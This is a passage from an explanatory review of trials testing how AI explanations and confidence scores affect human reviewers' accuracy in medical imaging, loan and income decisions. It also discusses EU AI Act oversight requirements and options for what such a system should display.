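In a later medical trial, explanation quality varied from case to case. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays. Most had learned to read X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the software suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with only the suggestion, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. They never saw the software's confidence.

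Three radiologists had rated the correctness of each explanation on a scale from 1 to 7. If the suggested diagnosis was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation pointed out features that would be relevant to that diagnosis. An explanation could therefore be rated largely correct even when the diagnosis was wrong. The ratings also didn't measure faithfulness, since a medically correct explanation may not reflect what the network used.

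Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half, which gives four combinations with the software's advice.

| Advice | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Revealing": may expose the mistake | "Misleading": may make the mistake convincing |
| Right | "Confusing": may cast doubt on a good suggestion | "Convincing": may support a good suggestion |

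Compared with no explanation, heat maps lowered participants' accuracy by 4.9 percentage points in the misleading and confusing cases. Adding a written explanation to the heat map still lowered accuracy by 3.9 points compared with no explanation, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the revealing and convincing cases, the combination raised accuracy, but the paper gives the gain as 4.3 points in one passage and 6.3 in another.

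So these participants responded to explanation quality, at least when there was a heat map. But this helps only if better explanations tend to accompany correct advice. Using the smaller gain of 4.3 points, the net gain would be 0.5 × 4.3 − 0.5 × 3.9 = 0.2 points if explanation quality matched the correctness of the advice in half of all cases, and 2.7 points if it matched in 80%. Across all the cases in the trial, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four displays.

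In the three-hospital study, the heat maps for wrong flags were about as concentrated on the chest as those for right flags. If the two kinds of map also look equally good to a radiologist, even examining them carefully won't help her much in telling right flags from wrong ones.

When the advice was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with only a written explanation than with both a written explanation and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with only a heat map. They were 10.1 points more likely to accept wrong advice when its written explanation was among the more correct ones than when they saw no explanation. Some of the trial's results lost significance after a correction for multiple tests, but the benefit of combining both kinds of explanation in the revealing and convincing cases remained.

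Participants nevertheless liked the written explanations best and the heat maps least. They also judged the software with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the software with written explanations, although both used the same classifier. A hospital that chose the display its doctors preferred could therefore choose the one that made them worst at catching wrong advice.

### More explanation, more confidence in mistakes

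*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) found a similar tendency among specialists, although only six radiologists took part. They judged whether 36 lung nodules on CT scans were malignant, with help from a model. For a third of the nodules, they saw only the model's malignancy score. For another third, they also saw its scores for features such as roundness and edge sharpness. For the rest, they saw all these scores and example images of each feature.

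Half of the model's predictions were wrong by design. With the fullest explanation, the radiologists did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. They also tended to be more confident in the model's wrong predictions when they were given more explanation. "Confidence" here means how much the radiologists believed the model, since they were not shown the probability that a prediction was correct.

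Each display included only six wrong predictions and covered different nodules, so some of the difference may come from the nodules themselves. The radiologists also saw a single slice instead of the three-dimensional scan they were used to. Gallée and colleagues suggest this may have made them less sure of themselves and easier to persuade.

The model in this trial predicts malignancy from its representations of the features it displays as explanations, so these explanations were closer to its actual computation than a heat map added afterwards. If the tendency is real, even a fairly faithful explanation can make a mistake more convincing, because it accurately shows the evidence that led to the wrong prediction.

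Other explanations have neither helped nor clearly misled people. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), 300 people judged 50 cases each. Half predicted people's incomes, and half predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Some had no help, some saw an AI prediction, and some saw the prediction with an Anchor. An Anchor is an if-then rule listing feature values that nearly always lead to the same prediction, whatever the other features are.

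Participants followed the AI's correct predictions more often than its wrong ones, so they could recognise some mistakes. Seeing the rules made no significant difference. Of the 200 people who saw predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the AI, and four of those had also seen the rules.

### What a displayed confidence adds

In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, participants predicted people's incomes and could change their answers after seeing a model's prediction. Dorsch and Moll (2024) report in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* that a sentence stating the model's confidence helped participants decide when to trust it, but an explanation charting how much each feature contributed did not.

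Participants could have estimated the model's confidence by adding up the contributions in the chart, as the regression did in the experiments on text, but Dorsch and Moll think ordinary users are unlikely to do this because it requires technical knowledge.

Accounts of the experiment differ on whether seeing the model's confidence also made participants more accurate. Dorsch and Moll report no significant increase, which they attribute to people and the model finding the same cases difficult. Participants who saw low confidence would then have reason to doubt a prediction, but would not have a better answer. But Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, describe confidence as more effective than explanations at improving both trust and accuracy.

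Papantonis and Belle ran a trial with 112 participants, who predicted whether people earned more than $100,000 a year. After 12 practice cases, each participant judged 16 people, first alone and then with a model's help. The model predicted 75% of the cases correctly. One group saw only its predictions, and a second group also saw its confidence.

A third group saw the predictions, the confidence and the model's accuracy for each of the two possible answers. The model was right 91% of the time when it predicted the lower salary, but only 59% of the time when it predicted the higher one. A fourth group saw all of this plus charts of SHAP values.

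Participants who saw the model's confidence were significantly more accurate than the model itself (75%), but those who saw only its predictions were not. Adding the model's record and the SHAP charts didn't improve accuracy further. The charts did help people understand the model. When asked which feature had influenced one prediction most, 64.3% of those who had seen charts answered correctly, compared with nobody in the other groups. But they did no better than the other groups on two questions about whether a prediction was wrong.

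The model helped most when it was confident and the participant was not. This was true even for participants who never saw the model's confidence, so displaying it can't be the whole reason. Confident predictions are usually more accurate, and people who are unsure are more willing to change their answer.

When both the participant and the model were confident, accuracy fell slightly after participants saw the model's help, but the fall was significant only in the group with SHAP charts. Papantonis and Belle suggest that these participants may have relied too much on the model or had too much information to keep track of.

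### Loans and job applications

Of these analyses, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) is the most recent and shows most clearly how strongly confidence affects decisions. Cau and Spano reanalysed two of their own trials, in which 146 participants judged loan applications and 96 judged job applications. For each application, participants saw the model's recommendation, its confidence and an explanation, then decided whether to accept or reject the applicant.

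Some participants got a local explanation, which showed how much each feature contributed to that recommendation. Others got what Cau and Spano call a model-centric explanation, such as an Anchor rule or a summary of how the model generally behaves. Every participant in the reanalysis got an explanation, so the reanalysis can compare the two types but can't show whether either is better than no explanation.

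The two trials also measured confidence differently. The loan trial used an entropy-based score from 0 to 100, where low meant below 44.3 and high meant above 61.6. The job application trial used a calibrated probability, where low meant below 55% and high meant above 80%.

Cau and Spano first looked at 1,066 decisions in which the model's recommendation was correct. High confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83, and a local explanation multiplied them by 1.46. The table shows the share of correct decisions calculated from their regression coefficients.

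| Model's confidence | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 49% | 59% |
| High | 73% | 81% |

High confidence raised the share of correct decisions by 22 to 24 points. The local explanation raised it by 8 to 9 points, although Cau and Spano put the increase at about 6%. They found no significant interaction between confidence and explanation, so local explanations seem to have been about as useful at low confidence as at high.

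These results don't show that confidence helps people catch mistakes. Every recommendation in the table was right, so the right decision was always to agree with the model. Someone who followed every confident recommendation without thinking would have scored 100% in the high-confidence row. To tell whether confidence helps, we would also need to know how often participants followed confident recommendations that were wrong.

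The loan trial included such recommendations, but the reanalysis left them out. Cau and Spano had balanced the loan applications so that high-confidence recommendations were wrong as often as low-confidence ones. Participants therefore couldn't benefit from favoring the high-confidence recommendations, although a calibrated model's confidence would be informative in ordinary use.

Cau and Spano did analyse wrong recommendations with low confidence. They used six questions to measure participants' need for cognition, meaning how much people enjoy effortful thinking, and found that the effect of the explanation depended on it in these cases. Local explanations reduced the share who copied the wrong recommendation from about 28% to 11% among people with a low need for cognition, but raised it from 17% to about 24% among those with a high need.

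Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may study the explanation more closely and use it to justify the recommendation. The evidence for this is weak, since the analysis covers only 133 decisions, fewer than one per participant, and the interaction had a p-value of 0.041. The percentages are also uncertain. The published coefficients for job applications imply a fall from 81% to 62% in the first group and a rise from 67% to 80% in the second, which match those percentages in direction but are at very different levels.

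If the pattern holds, an organisation can't protect itself from persuasive explanations just by choosing thoughtful reviewers. Adapting explanations to each reviewer's personality, as Cau and Spano propose, would also be hard before a larger trial confirms the effect.

### Explaining the confidence itself

A person who sees "93%" may want to know why the number isn't lower. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, answer this by finding a small change to the input that would move the confidence past a chosen level $T$ without changing the predicted class. Their method looks for the altered input $x'$ that minimises

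$$\lVert x-x'\rVert_{1,w}+|U(x')-T|,$$

where the first term is a weighted distance from the original input $x$ and $U(x')$ is the confidence on the altered one. The search also requires $U(x')$ to lie on the chosen side of $T$ and the predicted class to stay the same.

In one example, the model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000. If the same person were a manager, the prediction would stay the same but the confidence would fall to 30.1%. Le and colleagues define confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the two classes, so 57.8% corresponds to a probability of 78.9% for the predicted class.

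They tested these explanations on 180 people. Half saw a model that predicted incomes, and half saw one that predicted whether employees would leave a company. In each half, 30 people got tables of counterfactual examples, 30 got graphs of how the model's confidence changes with one feature, and 30 got no explanation. Each question described three people, and participants had to pick the one whose prediction the model would be most confident in.

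Compared with no explanation, both the tables and the graphs improved participants' answers and raised their trust in the model. The improvement in answers is unsurprising, because the control group had not been shown how the features affected the confidence. Some participants misread the tables. For example, when job levels appeared as numbers, many assumed that the confidence rose steadily with the level.

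Le and colleagues didn't test whether participants could identify wrong predictions. The increase in trust may not help them do so, since an explanation can correctly show why a model is 99% confident in a wrong prediction. A counterfactual could expose a mistake if the confidence depended on something irrelevant. For example, a loan officer might doubt a recommendation if the model's confidence fell sharply when the applicant's postcode changed, but she would have to recognise that the postcode shouldn't matter so much.

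### Confident, convincing and wrong

A model's confidence can be high or low, and its explanation can be convincing or unconvincing, so a reviewer can face four combinations. None of the trials described here varied both confidence and explanation quality, so we have to infer how people would respond to each combination.

| Confidence | Explanation | Likely response to a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
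| High | Convincing | Most likely to accept it |
| High | Unconvincing | May notice the problem but accept it anyway |
| Low | Convincing | May check it, or let the explanation settle the doubt |
| Low | Unconvincing | Most likely to reject it |

A wrong prediction is probably most dangerous when the model's confidence is high and the explanation is convincing, because a reviewer who sees both has no obvious reason to look further. In Cau and Spano's trials, high confidence greatly increased agreement with the model, and Kayser and colleagues found that more correct explanations made wrong advice harder to reject. This risk also weakens Saporta and colleagues' suggestion that heat maps may be safer to use for confident positive findings.

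When a model is confident but wrong, a reviewer has a better chance of noticing the error if the explanation is unconvincing, because it can prompt her to check. But people may ignore the flaws in an explanation, as many did in the age-guessing trial. They may also reject a correct prediction because its explanation is unconvincing, as in the cases that Kayser and colleagues call confusing.

When a model reports low confidence, a convincing explanation may undo the benefit of that warning. Cau and Spano's results for people with a high need for cognition are consistent with this concern, although they compared types of explanation rather than good explanations with poor ones. When confidence is low and the explanation is poor, the main problem is likely to be that users check predictions unnecessarily or reject correct ones.

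Unsure mistakes can still outnumber confident ones. Suppose a calibrated model makes 100 predictions at 95% confidence and 100 at 60%, so that 5 of the confident ones and 40 of the unsure ones are wrong. In Cau and Spano's trials, people given local explanations accepted 81% of correct predictions made with high confidence and 59% of those made with low confidence. If people accept wrong predictions at the same rates, about 4 confident mistakes and 24 unsure ones will get through. Each confident mistake is harder to catch, but a reviewer who checks only confident predictions will miss most of the errors.

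An unconvincing explanation, like the heat map of the metal marker, can also be the more faithful one, so replacing it with a more convincing one could hide a mistake.

### Choosing what to display

Providers of high-risk systems for the European market will have to consider these effects, because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires them to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, watch for problems, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't prescribe a particular explanation or confidence display. Dorsch and Moll point out that Article 13 similarly requires systems to be "sufficiently transparent" but leaves open what that means.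 An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

The simplest policy is to show an explanation with every prediction, which gives reviewers a chance to notice mistakes that the explanation exposes. Chu, Kayser, Alufaisan and their colleagues all tested this on people, and none found a significant improvement in overall accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone. Written explanations alone made wrong advice more persuasive than heat maps did, so the type of explanation matters.

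A system could instead show explanations only when confidence is above a threshold. This would hide many unstable explanations, at least for models like the random forests in the tabular experiments. But it would also remove explanations from the predictions that most need review. Deferring the most uncertain explanations has the same drawback. In the example above, hiding explanations for predictions at 60% confidence would remove them from 40 of the 45 mistakes.

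Cau and Spano's results are another reason for caution, because local explanations helped people accept correct recommendations even when the model's confidence was low, and may have helped some people reject wrong ones. But they compared local explanations with other explanations, so their results don't show what happens when people get no explanation.

The commercial chest X-ray software already works this way, with a threshold of 15%, but Hong and colleagues' trial of its displays didn't compare different thresholds. If a real abnormality scores 14%, the radiologist gets no map of it, although the near misses in the three-hospital study suggest that such a map can contain useful evidence.

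Showing confidence beside every explanation avoids this problem. Papantonis and Belle tested such displays, as did Cau and Spano, and people clearly used the number. This is the better-supported choice when the model is well calibrated, because a low number can prompt a review and the explanation can help with it. Its weakness is that a high number may make a mistake more convincing.

Showing users the model's past record can partly correct for this. In Papantonis and Belle's trial, some participants were unsure, disagreed with the model and then saw that it was confident. When it predicted the lower salary, 60% of those who knew only its confidence switched to its answer, compared with 89% of those who also knew that such predictions were right 91% of the time. When it predicted the higher salary, which it did less reliably, the figures were 57% and 41%. These differences come from too few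 cases to be statistically reliable, but they suggest that people can use information about how far to trust a confidence score.

A separate indicator could show users how reliable the explanation is. It might be based on stability, a normalised deletion test, or intervals like those of BayesLIME. Papantonis and Belle propose telling users how robust an explanation is, hoping to make users more sceptical of weak ones, but they didn't test this.

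People might wrongly take the mark as a judgment of the prediction. If a network mistakes an old scar for a tumour, a stable and faithful heat map of the scar would deserve a high mark. A radiologist who saw "93%" and "reliable explanation" might be even less likely to question the diagnosis. To test this, researchers could give people right and wrong predictions at the same high confidence, with convincing and unconvincing explanations, and show the mark to only half of the participants. The mark would be useful if those who saw it rejected more of the wrong predictions without rejecting more of the right ones.
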